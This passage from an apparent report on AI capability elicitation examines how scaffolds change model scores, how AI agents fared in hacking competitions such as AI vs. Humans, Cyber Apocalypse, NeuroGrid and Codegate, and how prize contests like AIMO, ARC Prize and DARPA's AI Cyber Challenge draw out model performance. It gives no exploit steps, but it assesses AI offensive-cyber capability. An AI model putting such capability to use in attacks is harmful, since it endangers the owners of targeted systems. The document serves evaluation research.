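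The transcripts point to a few specific causes. The command line in pi has no default time limit, so when a program hung, the agent sometimes waited until the whole run ended. GPT-6 Astra usually avoided this by setting its own time limits. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. This ended 48 Kimi K3 runs because the model kept leaving out a required part of its edit command. In one image-editing task, Kimi K3 made the same mistake in pi and another scaffold, and the program hung both times. The other scaffold stopped the program after five minutes and notified the model, which found the error and passed. In pi, the model received no further output and failed the task.

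Liu and Han traced their largest well-measured loss to a similar detail. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when a long response reaches the output limit, and 34 runs ended that way, 33 of which failed. Raising the limit recovered some of these tasks, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

The tester can also cause such losses. Liu and Han note that one scaffold in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. A tester who had built only the minimal connection might have concluded that the scaffold was poor.

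Most of these would count as spurious failures under METR's 2024 guidelines. If large score gaps between scaffolds come mostly from such faults, a model should score about the same in two scaffolds that a team has debugged for it, as Opus 4.5 did in ReAct and Claude Code.

The results in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* are harder to explain this way. The author registered the hypotheses in advance and tested five models in ReAct and in two scaffolds that made the model plan first. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored up to 28 points higher with planning. That figure excludes runs stopped by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. Agents in the planning scaffolds also recovered from mistakes more often. But ReAct had different web tools, and the author had switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. Making a model write a plan may restore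 some of that reasoning. The author also predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this.

### Whether models work best in their makers' scaffolds

Training can improve an agent more than an outside team's scaffold does. In a 2024 experiment, METR gave several versions of GPT-4 the same basic scaffold and 195 tasks. The version that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions solved about 5%, and the June 2023 version solved about 30%, a gain METR puts at 26 points. METR then added better tools and a second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step. These additions raised the score by another 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

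The first gain may be overstated, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The second may be understated, because METR could not fine-tune GPT-4 freely and left many obvious techniques untried, and it expected that substantial further gains were possible. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one, so a tester who had picked either would have under-elicited the model.

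If training has such a large effect, a developer that trains a model inside its own scaffold could make the model depend on that scaffold. This happens in small open models. *DCAS* (2026) found that scores varied more between scaffolds for every fine-tuned model it tested than for any model that had not been fine-tuned. *Orchard* (2026) reports an extreme case, Scale-SWE, which solves 64% of SWE-bench Verified in its own scaffold and produces only invalid output in any other.

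The evidence on large commercial models is less clear. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could improve Claude and Claude Code together in ways that outsiders can't copy, but say their data can't show whether it already does. In five experiments, testers ran such models both in their makers' scaffolds and in others. Eight of the comparisons in the table come from Li and colleagues and from Liu and Han. The tasks are everyday digital work in *EverydayBench* (2026), moving code between operating systems in *OS-Bench* (2026), and fixing bugs in business software in *BC-Bench* (2026).

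| Study | Model and tasks | Maker's scaffold | Best other scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, TUA-Bench | 68.9% | 65.4% |
| | Claude Opus 5, ALE-CLI | 54.3% | 53.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2% | 57.1% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, TUA-Bench | 63.7% | 66.4% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, ALE-CLI | 56.3% | 58.5% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.6% | 60.3% |
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5, 45 hardest tasks | 80.7% | 84.4% |
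| | Claude Opus 5.5, 391 other tasks | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| *EverydayBench* | GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.5% | 22.1% |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 39.0% | 32.5% |
| *OS-Bench* | Claude Opus 4.8, Linux | 19.8% | 26.4% |
| *BC-Bench* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.4% | 58.4% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.5% | 65.1% |

The maker's scaffold leads in six of the 13 comparisons. The table is slightly biased against it, because several rows compare its single score with the best of up to four others, and picking the highest score favors lucky results. Even so, a scaffold with a strong general advantage would lead more often.

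*PolyWorkBench* (2026) looks like better evidence for such an advantage. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92% of its tasks in Claude Code but only 70% in Codex, its lowest pass rate in the four scaffolds. But Codex belongs to a rival developer, and a model that does badly in Codex might do well in a neutral scaffold. In *OS-Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol did better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in the other scaffolds tested.

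### Why Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 on one test only

Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench but did not improve it on METR's tasks. Training for Claude Code can't fully explain the CORE-Bench gain, because METR tested the same model in the same product and should have seen any general advantage from that training too. *BC-Bench*, which ran Opus 4.5 five times on each of 101 tasks, also found no significant difference between Claude Code and GitHub Copilot.

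The quality of the other scaffold explains more. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 had scored below the older Opus 4.1 on *CORE-Bench Hard*, a sign that the scaffold was limiting its score. METR's results showed no such sign. Its scaffolds gave Opus 4.5 a time horizon of almost five hours, well above the figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few months earlier. METR had also compared Opus 4.5 in its two scaffolds, while the Princeton team had used CORE-Agent for every model.

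The type of task probably also contributed. Installing and running other people's code, as CORE-Bench requires, is ordinary work for a coding product. Habits that are harmless in such work can hurt performance on some of METR's tasks. In one task, the agent could query an unknown function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used up most of its queries with an automated script that didn't print the answers. Li and colleagues found that the best scaffold changed with the benchmark for four of their five models.

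Running Opus 4.5 in ReAct on CORE-Bench, and in CORE-Agent on METR's tasks, would help separate these explanations. If CORE-Agent was the main problem, ReAct should come close to Claude Code's 78% on CORE-Bench, and CORE-Agent should do badly on METR's tasks. If the type of task mattered more, Claude Code should beat ReAct by a wide margin on CORE-Bench. None of these studies ran that experiment. From the evidence so far, the main cause appears to be a poor match between Opus 4.5 and CORE-Agent, and a tester who uses only one scaffold can easily miss such a mismatch.

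## AI teams in hacking competitions

A hacking competition gives every team the same challenges and the same deadline, and a server checks each flag automatically. Since 2025 some organisers have let AI agents enter, which shows what several independent teams can get AI to do and how their agents compare with human hackers. Most of these contests use the Jeopardy format, in which teams attempt separate capture-the-flag challenges in any order. Organisers usually write new challenges for each event, so models can't have memorised the flags, as they may have with InterCode-CTF.

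### AI vs. Humans

Palisade Research, the nonprofit that had raised the InterCode-CTF score, wanted to know whether outside teams could get better results from AI than an in-house team could. In March 2025, it and Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, ran a contest called AI vs. Humans. Teams had 48 hours for 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). To make entry easy, the organisers picked challenges that an agent could solve without connecting to other machines.

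Petrov and Volkov aimed for a difficulty at which Palisade's own agent, React&Plan, would solve about half the challenges. It solved 14 of the 20, and four other agents solved 19.

| Agent | Solved, of 20 | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade, using Claude Code | 19 | 21 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 |
| Imperturbable | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 |
| Palisade, using React&Plan | 14 | 66 |

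All the AI agents failed the same challenge, so pooling their answers would not have raised the score above 19. About 14% of the human teams solved it, according to Anthropic, which had entered Claude in the contest. Hack The Box, the organiser, suggests in *AI vs Human* (2025) that solving it may have required running the program and inspecting its memory, which it assumes AI agents can't do. But Claude Code can run programs, so the assumption was wrong for at least one entrant.

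Nineteen human teams solved all 20 challenges, so a team that missed one could rank no higher than 20th. Speed decided the order among teams with equal scores, so the 13 places between CAI and Imperturbable reflect only how fast each agent finished. Such a difference can mean little. Anthropic's entry finished 30th with 19 solves, a result that matches the agent Palisade lists as FCT. It started 32 minutes late because the researcher responsible for launching it was moving into a new apartment. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have placed 22nd if it had started on time.

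The best agent's percentile depends on which teams count as competitors:

- 20 ÷ 403 registered teams = 5.0%, or the top 5%
- 20 ÷ 158 teams that solved at least one challenge = 12.7%, or the top 13%

The other 245 teams solved nothing, and many of them probably never tried. The top 13% figure therefore more fairly describes how the agent did against active competitors, although solving one challenge is a low bar for counting a team as active.

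The organisers also disagree about how many AI teams took part. Palisade lists seven agents from six teams, four of them with 19 solves. Hack The Box counts eight AI teams, five of them with 19 solves, and describes all 403 registered teams as human. Anthropic agrees that there were eight and puts Claude fourth among them, while FCT is third in Palisade's table. One more AI team with 19 solves, ranked between 22nd and 29th, would explain most of these differences. The disagreement doesn't affect the main result, since in every count several independent agents stopped at the same score.

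### Effort and score

CAI, Palisade's best agent and an individual entrant called Imperturbable each solved 19 challenges. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their scaffold, while Imperturbable spent 17 hours adapting two existing ones, Claude Code and a hacking agent called EnIGMA. Most of Imperturbable's prompt changes were meant to stop the model from guessing flags from a puzzle's theme, make it inspect the files before choosing a strategy, or recommend tools that language models can use easily. Palisade's agent was ordinary Claude Code with a prompt about capture-the-flag challenges.

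The other 483 hours may have produced gains that the score doesn't reflect. CAI's developers were building a general framework that they later used in other contests, while Imperturbable started from software that others had already done a lot of work on. The contest also couldn't reward extra effort, because only one challenge remained after the first 19 and no AI team solved it. If the 500 hours had produced an agent that could handle much harder problems, its score would have been the same.

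The result shows that a second team can sometimes match a first team's score with very little work. For a tester who has spent months on a scaffold, a 17-hour attempt by an outsider is a quick check.

### Cyber Apocalypse

A week later, Palisade added an AI track to Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box's annual public contest, which had 62 challenges in many more fields. The contest attracted 8,129 human teams, and 3,994 of them solved at least one challenge. Only two AI teams entered, with four agents in total.

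| Agent | Solved, of 62 | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade, using Claude Code | 5 | 2,496 |
| Palisade, using Aider | 3 | 2,953 |
| Palisade, using React&Plan | 2 | 3,199 |

Rank 859 is in the top 10.6% of registered teams and the top 21.5% of teams that solved at least one challenge. Petrov and Volkov round these down to 10% and 21%.

About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to work with a remote machine, for example by attacking a server over a network. Palisade had not built its scaffold to do that, so its agents were clearly under-elicited, and Palisade knew the cause. Another team's agent reached 32% on the same challenges, but the best published score would have been 8% if Palisade's agents had been the only entrants.

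The missing connection doesn't explain the whole shortfall. About 21 challenges needed no remote machine, and Palisade's best agent solved at most five of those. The same set-up had solved 19 of 20 challenges the week before. The local challenges may have been harder, or Palisade may have put less work into this event.

CAI's result is also a lower bound on its ability. Its developers at Alias Robotics switched it off after three hours (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025, *Cybersecurity AI*). It was 22nd at that point and fell to 859th as human teams kept working for the remaining days. Neither rank is a good measure of the agent, because most teams had not got far when it was 22nd, and the 859th place compares three hours of work with several days.

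### The one-hour time horizon

Because the agents had not come close to solving every challenge in Cyber Apocalypse, Petrov and Volkov could use the results to estimate a time horizon. They measured how long each challenge takes a person using Hack The Box's median time from when a participant downloads the files or starts the target machine to when they submit the flag. They then applied METR's method to these times and got a horizon of about one hour.

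That figure depends on whose times are used. Anyone could enter, so the field ranged from casual players to professionals. Petrov and Volkov used a team's final rank to measure its expertise and repeated the calculation, counting different percentages of the top teams as experts. The estimates stayed within the same order of magnitude. Petrov and Volkov describe the result as an hour of a median participant's effort, although their main curve uses times from the top 1% of teams.

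One hour is a reasonable rough estimate of the time horizon in spring 2025, but its errors are too large for researchers to detect a modest improvement in elicitation with it. Recorded human times can include time spent sleeping, eating or working on another challenge, which makes the estimate too high. They also leave out everyone who gave up, which lowers the estimate because the times for a hard challenge come only from people good enough to solve it. The strongest agent's early exit lowers it further.

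One challenge from later that year shows how much the choice of human baseline matters. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a cryptography problem that GPT-5 solved in 35 minutes. The median time for the human teams that solved it was 5 hours 52 minutes, and the fastest team needed 25 minutes. GPT-5 was about ten times as fast as a typical successful team but slower than the best one. The clock started when the organisers published the problem, so the median includes any time before a team began work on it.

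### NeuroGrid

Hack The Box ran a much larger comparison, NeuroGrid, over 72 hours in November 2025. Human teams and AI teams worked on the same 36 challenges in nine fields. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing for security managers, 958 human teams and 120 AI teams attempted at least one challenge. The best human team solved all 36 and the best AI team solved 32.

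The briefing's main figure is that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams. Hack The Box calculated this by dividing the AI solve rate by the human solve rate on each challenge and averaging the results. This method gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly any humans solve. Suppose the AI and human solve rates are 40% and 20% on one challenge, and 4% and 0.5% on another. The ratios are 2 and 8, which average 5, but the AI teams' overall solve rate is only about 2.1 times as high.

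Hack The Box also reports average solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7, counting only teams that completed at least one challenge. Including teams that tried but solved nothing lowers the implied rates to about 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7. The AI teams' advantage is therefore 1.7, 2.7 or 3.2, depending on the method and on which teams count as competitors.

Under Hack The Box's method, the ratio falls from 3.2 overall to 2.84 in the top quarter of each group, 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top 5%. Hack The Box takes this to mean that AI adds less capability to people who are already experts. Part of the decline is arithmetic, because the ratio can't exceed 2 on a challenge that half of the leading human teams solve, however good the AI teams are. The top 5% of 120 teams is also only six teams.

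The company has an interest in the conclusion, because it sells training and the briefing recommends training staff to work with AI. The basic scores have some outside support. An entrant known as 0ca, whose agent came fifth among the AI teams, also reports that the top human team solved three challenges that no AI team solved. The AI teams therefore solved 33 challenges between them, one more than the best AI team solved alone. The briefing reports that AI teams were 1.4 times as fast as human teams across the whole field, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average. Both report that the best AI teams were several times faster than the best human teams.

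Sources also differ on how much the people behind the AI teams did. Hack The Box describes the teams as AI working with a "human-in-the-loop". In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca calls the event an AI-only competition between autonomous agents and reports solving nothing by hand. But the same account lists five challenges under a heading about human-in-the-loop work and describes encouraging agents to try new approaches when they gave up. A person who can tell that an agent has quit too early contributes some of the skill, so the 32 solves may be the result of people directing AI to an unknown extent.

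### One score, several causes

0ca's log breaks one team's score down by model and scaffold. A free model, Grok 4.1 Fast, solved eight challenges in 0ca's own scaffold, BoxPwnr. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved ten more in the same scaffold. Interactive work with Sonnet 4.5 in the code editor Cursor added five. Claude Code, also with Sonnet 4.5, added three, one of them incomplete, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex added four on the last day.

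The first ten additional solves came mostly from better models, since the scaffold stayed the same. 0ca credits the next three to Claude Code's scaffold, though another attempt with the old scaffold might have solved some of them. The last four came after the model and scaffold both changed, so their effects can't be separated. Each step was also tried only on challenges that earlier steps had left unsolved, so four late solves could represent more ability than eight early ones.

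A team's score reflects both the model it used and how well it elicited that model's capabilities. Teams in these contests chose their own models, and Palisade's table of results doesn't list them. In AI vs. Humans, the gap between 19 and 14 solved challenges could mean that the lower teams elicited less from an equally good model, or that they used a weaker one well. CAI's results are even harder to interpret, because in its later contests the agent combined other companies' models with alias1, Alias Robotics' own security model. Even Palisade's two agents, which came from one organisation, differed in more than the scaffold if they ran on different models.

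The size of the budget also affects the score. 0ca held back the expensive models because of concerns about money, time and health, and regretted it after GPT-5.1-Codex solved two hard challenges at the end. NeuroGrid's winner, CAI, ran for 43 hours and captured 41 of the 45 flags, while 0ca captured 38. (Some challenges had more than one flag.) The three-flag gap could easily come from 0ca using the best model only near the end.

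### Contests that were too hard

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions during 2025, which shows how much the choice of contest affects the result.

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, qualifier | 10th of 28 teams |
| PicoCTF, for high-school students | 297th of 10,460, with 32 of 41 challenges |
| AI vs. Humans | 30th of 161, with 19 of 20 |
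| Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, regional round | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF | No challenges solved |
| DEF CON qualifier | No challenges solved |
| Airbnb's invitational | 39th of about 180, with 15 of 30 |

The two scores of zero came within a month of the score of 19 out of 20. A test on which an entrant scores zero is as uninformative as a saturated one, because a much better scaffold might also have scored zero. About 70% of the human teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing.

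Anthropic's account includes several failures that METR's guidelines would class as spurious. In the defence contests, where teams protect a network from live attackers, one server showed every visitor an animated aquarium drawn in text characters. The animation filled Claude's memory for the session, an automatic summary replaced the full record, and the next instance of Claude lost track of the login attempt. In the qualifier, staff accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of a tool for running commands. At PicoCTF, Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher copied challenges into a chat window, and did far better with access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. Anthropic ran into these problems with its own model, so a developer's knowledge of a model doesn't guarantee good elicitation.

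Later that year, GPT-5 did well in difficult contests with very little elicitation. Reworr and colleagues either pasted each challenge into ChatGPT with a short general prompt or used Codex, and showed the model the error message when a solution failed. With only ten solves across three events, GPT-5 placed 25th of 368 active teams in the ASIS qualifier, 49th of 474 in CorCTF and 43rd of 518 in the snakeCTF qualifier. Claude and GPT-5 did not attempt the same challenges, so the contrast with Claude's zero scores in Anthropic's results could come from a better model or from easier problems.

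### Fast starts

Agents often climb the scoreboard quickly and then stall. At Airbnb's contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour, which put it fourth, but only two more over the next two days. The same thing happened in July 2026 at Codegate, a South Korean competition. The university KAIST and the competition's organising forum built an AI entrant that worked without human help and joined 20 human teams in the 24-hour final as an invited player. It was 18th at 11 a.m. on the first day and 7th by 2 p.m., according to a report from the hall (김, 2026, *"KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"*). It finished 18th in the general division and second in the junior division, which is for competitors under 19 (김, 2026, *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*).

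An agent's rank in the first few hours of a contest is a poor guide to what it can do, because it solves most of what it can within minutes or hours, while people continue to make progress on the hard challenges. Codegate's scoring exaggerates this early advantage because a challenge loses value as more teams solve it, so points from easy problems shrink during the contest. An organiser also said that many teams had solved challenges early but were holding back the flags to check them.

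Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues rely heavily on such ranks. They list CAI as first at the Dragos contest on industrial control systems, where it led at hours seven and eight but finished sixth. They attribute the fall to pausing it after 24 of the 48 hours. But by their timeline, CAI had scored its last points at hour 20, after it ran out of high-confidence challenges. The pause may have lowered its final rank, but its scoring had already slowed a great deal.

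Placing eighteenth at Codegate may be a stronger result than a top-5% finish in an open event, because the human finalists had come through a qualifying round with 3,333 participants. They probably used AI too. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that the strategy of combining several AI models decided who won. Because there was only one AI entrant, the contest can't show how much more another team would have got from the same models.

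### When the leading human teams use AI

By 2026, humans and AI agents were competing on the same teams in other contests as well. That year Hack The Box let teams in the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, its annual competition for company security teams, register separate accounts for agents. The 54 teams that did so included 17 of the top 25 but only 16 of the next 75. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents caused the better results, since strong teams may adopt new tools sooner. The agent accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags, but this probably understates AI's contribution, because a player could use a chatbot and submit the answer from an ordinary account.

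Fifteen teams solved every challenge in that contest, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. The number and mix of challenges changed between years, so AI may not be the only reason for the increase. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that at BSidesSF, an easier contest, 16 teams solved everything in 2026, whereas only one team had come close the year before. The top ten teams had automated the whole process with software that watched for new challenges, started several agents on each and submitted flags as soon as the agents found them. The winners ran different models side by side, and another model passed useful discoveries between them.

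The same account's author ran Claude Code on a $100-a-month subscription, with a one-line prompt and occasional steering, and solved almost every challenge, nearly as many as the winners' pipeline did. The main difference was speed, which depended largely on how many agents a team could afford to run. The winners' method of sharing discoveries might have helped a great deal on harder problems, but BSidesSF had none hard enough to test that. Include Security adds that agents still couldn't solve most challenges on their own at the hardest contests, such as DEF CON.

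Some players think the scoreboards are no longer meaningful. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a former member of the leading team TheHackersCrew, calls open contests pay-to-win and argues that they now measure how well teams coordinate agents and how much they spend. It adds that the contests aren't a good measure of skill with AI either, since most of the necessary software is free to download. OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* reports that the gap between the best teams and the rest of the top ten has been narrowing at every level of contest.

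A contest that rewards heavy spending still gives a realistic estimate of what a well-funded attacker might achieve, because such an attacker could also run hundreds of agents. But scoreboards don't show spending, so a reader can't tell whether a team scored higher through a better method or by spending more. A narrowing gap between teams' scores is just as ambiguous, because the teams may all have become good at elicitation, or the challenges may have become too easy to separate them.

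The human baseline has been weakened more. If the human teams are using AI, an agent that beats 90% of them has not beaten 90% of human hackers. Organisers have tried to separate human results from AI-assisted ones. KalmarCTF let teams declare low use of AI and ranked them on a separate scoreboard, as sylvie describes in *ritsec 2026*, but relied on them to police themselves. The Swiss university EPFL banned AI entirely from its LakeCTF final, where 80 people competed in one place for eight hours. Supervised finals like this can still provide human solving times, although from far fewer people than the thousands at Cyber Apocalypse.

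### RAND's re-test

RAND studied the same hacking challenges twice, several months apart, which again raises the problem of separate causes. The first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of the participants access to models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and AI's help was generally too small to be statistically significant. The participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots.

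In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues published a re-test with Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they intervened only minimally, when programs hung. They concluded that capture-the-flag tests may be approaching saturation and that future tests should include defenders who fight back.

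The re-test is good evidence about what a novice could do in 2026, but weak evidence that the first study under-elicited the 2025 models. The re-test used newer models and replaced the chatbot with an agent that didn't need a participant to carry out its suggestions. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another had already made on the target system, so not every solve was independent. Running Claude Opus 4.1 in Claude Code, on machines restored to their original state, would show how much of the earlier failure came from using the models as chatbots.

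## Prizes and bounties for getting the most out of a model

Organisers designed most of those hacking contests for people, and AI teams joined with whatever models and money they had. A contest designed for AI can set the tasks, hardware and scoring in advance, then pay for the best result. Palisade Research calls a prize for getting the highest performance out of AI an elicitation bounty. It tried a small one in 2025, but contests with prizes of up to $4 million already worked in much the same way.

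### What each rule does to the score

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) and ARC Prize both run contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Teams submit programs, which Kaggle runs on problems the teams have never seen. This hidden test set stops teams from fitting their programs to known answers, so they work on methods that should carry over to new problems. Scores on practice problems can still mislead them. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an entry to the third AIMO contest that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. The model solved all ten practice problems, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved nine. On the 50 hidden problems, the larger model averaged 39.3 and the smaller one averaged 31.0.

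The third AIMO contest gave each entry one graphics processor and five hours for all 50 problems, with no access to outside AI services, so a rich team couldn't win by buying more attempts. But the rules also steer teams towards the largest open model that fits on the processor, which makes their entries more alike. They exclude closed models, including the most capable ones. The time limit can also lower a model's score. When Nitarach raised gpt-oss-20b from eight attempts per problem to 32, the score fell from 31 to 26 because each attempt had less time.

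Entrants could submit once a day. Each score reveals a little about the hidden problems, so with unlimited submissions a team could gradually tune its program to them. But the limit also means teams can test fewer ideas, which favours methods that other teams have already shown to work. As a second protection, Kaggle uses one set of problems for the public leaderboard during the contest and another for the final ranking. A program that led the public leaderboard through luck or tuning will probably drop in the final ranking. The public leaderboard encourages effort, but it also shows teams whose methods to copy.

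If prize rules require winners to publish their code at the end, other teams can check and reuse it without the teams having influenced one another during the contest. Publishing code partway through raises later scores but makes the teams less independent. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) plan to use hidden tests, submission limits and offline runs, and to check entries for compliance after the deadline of a related contest.

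### The first two mathematics prizes

AIMO rewards programs that solve olympiad-level problems with whole-number answers, which a computer can grade. The first contest, in 2024, drew 1,161 teams, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. The winner solved 29 of 50 problems by generating 48 candidate solutions to each and choosing the answer by vote, and received $131,072. The contest was the first Kaggle competition for 32 of the top 100 users, so the prize reached people a tester would have been unlikely to hire.

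More than 2,000 teams entered the second contest, and a team from the chip company NVIDIA won with 34 out of 50. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes how team members in the United States submitted a model each evening and waited five hours for the score, after which colleagues in Armenia, Finland, Germany and Northern Ireland worked on it during their day. The team had trained the model on 540,000 problems and built a step for choosing among 64 candidate solutions, so their score measures training as well as elicitation. The rise from 29 to 34 also doesn't measure progress exactly, because the problems were new.

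In a separate test, OpenAI's o3-preview scored 43, 46 and 47 on the second contest's problems at three levels of compute. (Nitarach reports 50 out of 50 for commercial models "with sufficient compute", which may count more than one answer per problem.) The prize had drawn thousands of teams, but the best of them solved at least nine fewer problems than o3-preview, which they could not use. Even with many entrants, a contest restricted to open models can't replace a test of the best closed ones.

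### Four thousand teams and one popular model

The third contest came closer to a same-model experiment, because many teams built on gpt-oss-120b. It attracted more than 4,000 teams, according to Štefánik and colleagues. *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025), a post on a forum for users of the proof checker Lean, reports that the top leaderboard score had reached 38 out of 50 by 1 December 2025. It lists $270,000 for first place and almost $1.6 million for a score of 47. In April 2026 Nitarach reported a top leaderboard score of 46.

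Much of the software was shared too. Nitarach started from a public notebook, a document of runnable code that others can copy, whose web address suggests it had scored 44. The notebook makes eight attempts at each problem, lets the model run Python, and gives more weight in the vote to answers the model produced with more confidence. Fidaner (2026), in *SFT as Behavioral Regularization*, fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b but used nearly the same settings: eight attempts, the same randomness, a similar weighted vote, and limits of 128 turns per attempt and 900 seconds per problem. cyberzzhhss, in *Solving International Mathematical Olympiad with GPT-OSS-120B (AIMO3)*, also adapted a public baseline. Not everyone used this model, though. Štefánik and colleagues list a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, about a fifteenth the size of gpt-oss-120b, among the three highest-ranked, which is hard to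 reconcile with the scores Nitarach got from small models.

Nitarach submitted one unchanged version 21 times. The scores ranged from 34 to 42, with a mean of 39.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7. If 4,000 teams had each submitted that version once, and their scores were normally distributed with the same mean and spread, the expected top score would be about 45. The leading score of 46 may reflect a better method, but luck could account for most of its lead over an average run.

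Changing the prompt did no better than rerunning it unchanged. Mixing four strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, gave scores between 38 and 40. A prompt that told the model to start with code scored 41, then 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it. A single leaderboard score can therefore mislead, since a team that had submitted the code-first prompt only once might have reported the 41 as an improvement.

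Nitarach explains the failure by arguing that the attempts were already making different mistakes, so different prompts had nothing to add. The evidence is an estimate of the correlation between attempts at the same problem:

ρ̂ = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

Here N is the number of attempts, v is the number that were correct, and p̂ = v/N. All 19 estimates were negative because substituting v/N for p̂ reduces the formula to −1/(N − 1), which is −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three, whatever the model did. The estimates therefore contain no information about correlation. The leaderboard scores are still evidence that these prompts didn't help much, although most of them were run only once.

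The contest's hosts ran gpt-oss-120b many times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The model solved about 45.5 of the 50 private problems with 20 attempts, and about 49 with 100. Nitarach attributes the gap between 45.5 and the best voted score of 42 to choosing the wrong answer from among the attempts. Nitarach gives the gap as six points, but that is the difference between 45.5 and the mean score of 39.3. Some of the gap may have other causes, because eight attempts can miss a correct answer that appears in 20, and the leaderboard may have used different problems.

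So the model could produce right answers to almost every problem, though none of the thousands of teams competing for a large prize had scored above 46. The teams' similar scores did not show the limit of what the model could do. The ability they had not drawn out would matter most on tasks where success is easy to check, such as breaking into a computer.

### ARC Prize 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions, in which an agent has to explore and work out the goal. Most people find them easy. ARC Prize scores entries on hidden games and pays milestone prizes partway through the year to the best entries whose authors publish their code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) announced the first winners, who shared $37,500.

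| Place | Entry | Model | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tufa Labs, "The Duck" | Qwen 3.6 27B | The model writes and runs Python to study the game and act |
| 2 | Reki | Gemma-4-31B | The model looks at pictures of the board and picks its next moves |
| 3 | Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, "forge" | Gemma-4-31B | Like Reki's, with optional parts that propose and compare moves |

The highest-scoring run of forge had all the optional parts switched off. Tufa Labs also found that hand-made tools hurt its model, and credits its gains to better base models and to showing the model images. The two teams used different models and designs, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that elaborate scaffolds don't help small models much on these games. The added parts may also have failed to help because teams develop them on the public games, and forge's author warned that scores on those games did not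 reliably predict the leaderboard.

Reki and forge agree because both started from ARC Prize's official template. ARC Prize's *GPT OSS on Kaggle* offers this template to all entrants, with a warning that gpt-oss-120b runs slowly on the contest's hardware. Both replaced gpt-oss-120b with the same alternative model. ARC Prize now advises newcomers to copy a template or a winning entry and improve it. This makes entry much easier, but later results will be weaker evidence of what independent teams would have found.

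### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The US military's research agency, DARPA, spent far more on its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, and each received $2 million (DARPA, 2024). The top three finalists then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

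*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the finalists' code and the competition's records. The systems ran for about 143 hours on software with 63 planted flaws. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Teams mixed models freely, and the published spending shows which companies' models they relied on.

| Team | Final score | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
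|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $20,000 | $6,600 | $2,800 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $20,600 | $600 | none |
| Theori | 210.7 | $3,100 | $8,200 | $200 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $7,500 | $3,100 | $1,600 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $2,600 | $400 | none |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $700 | $400 | none |
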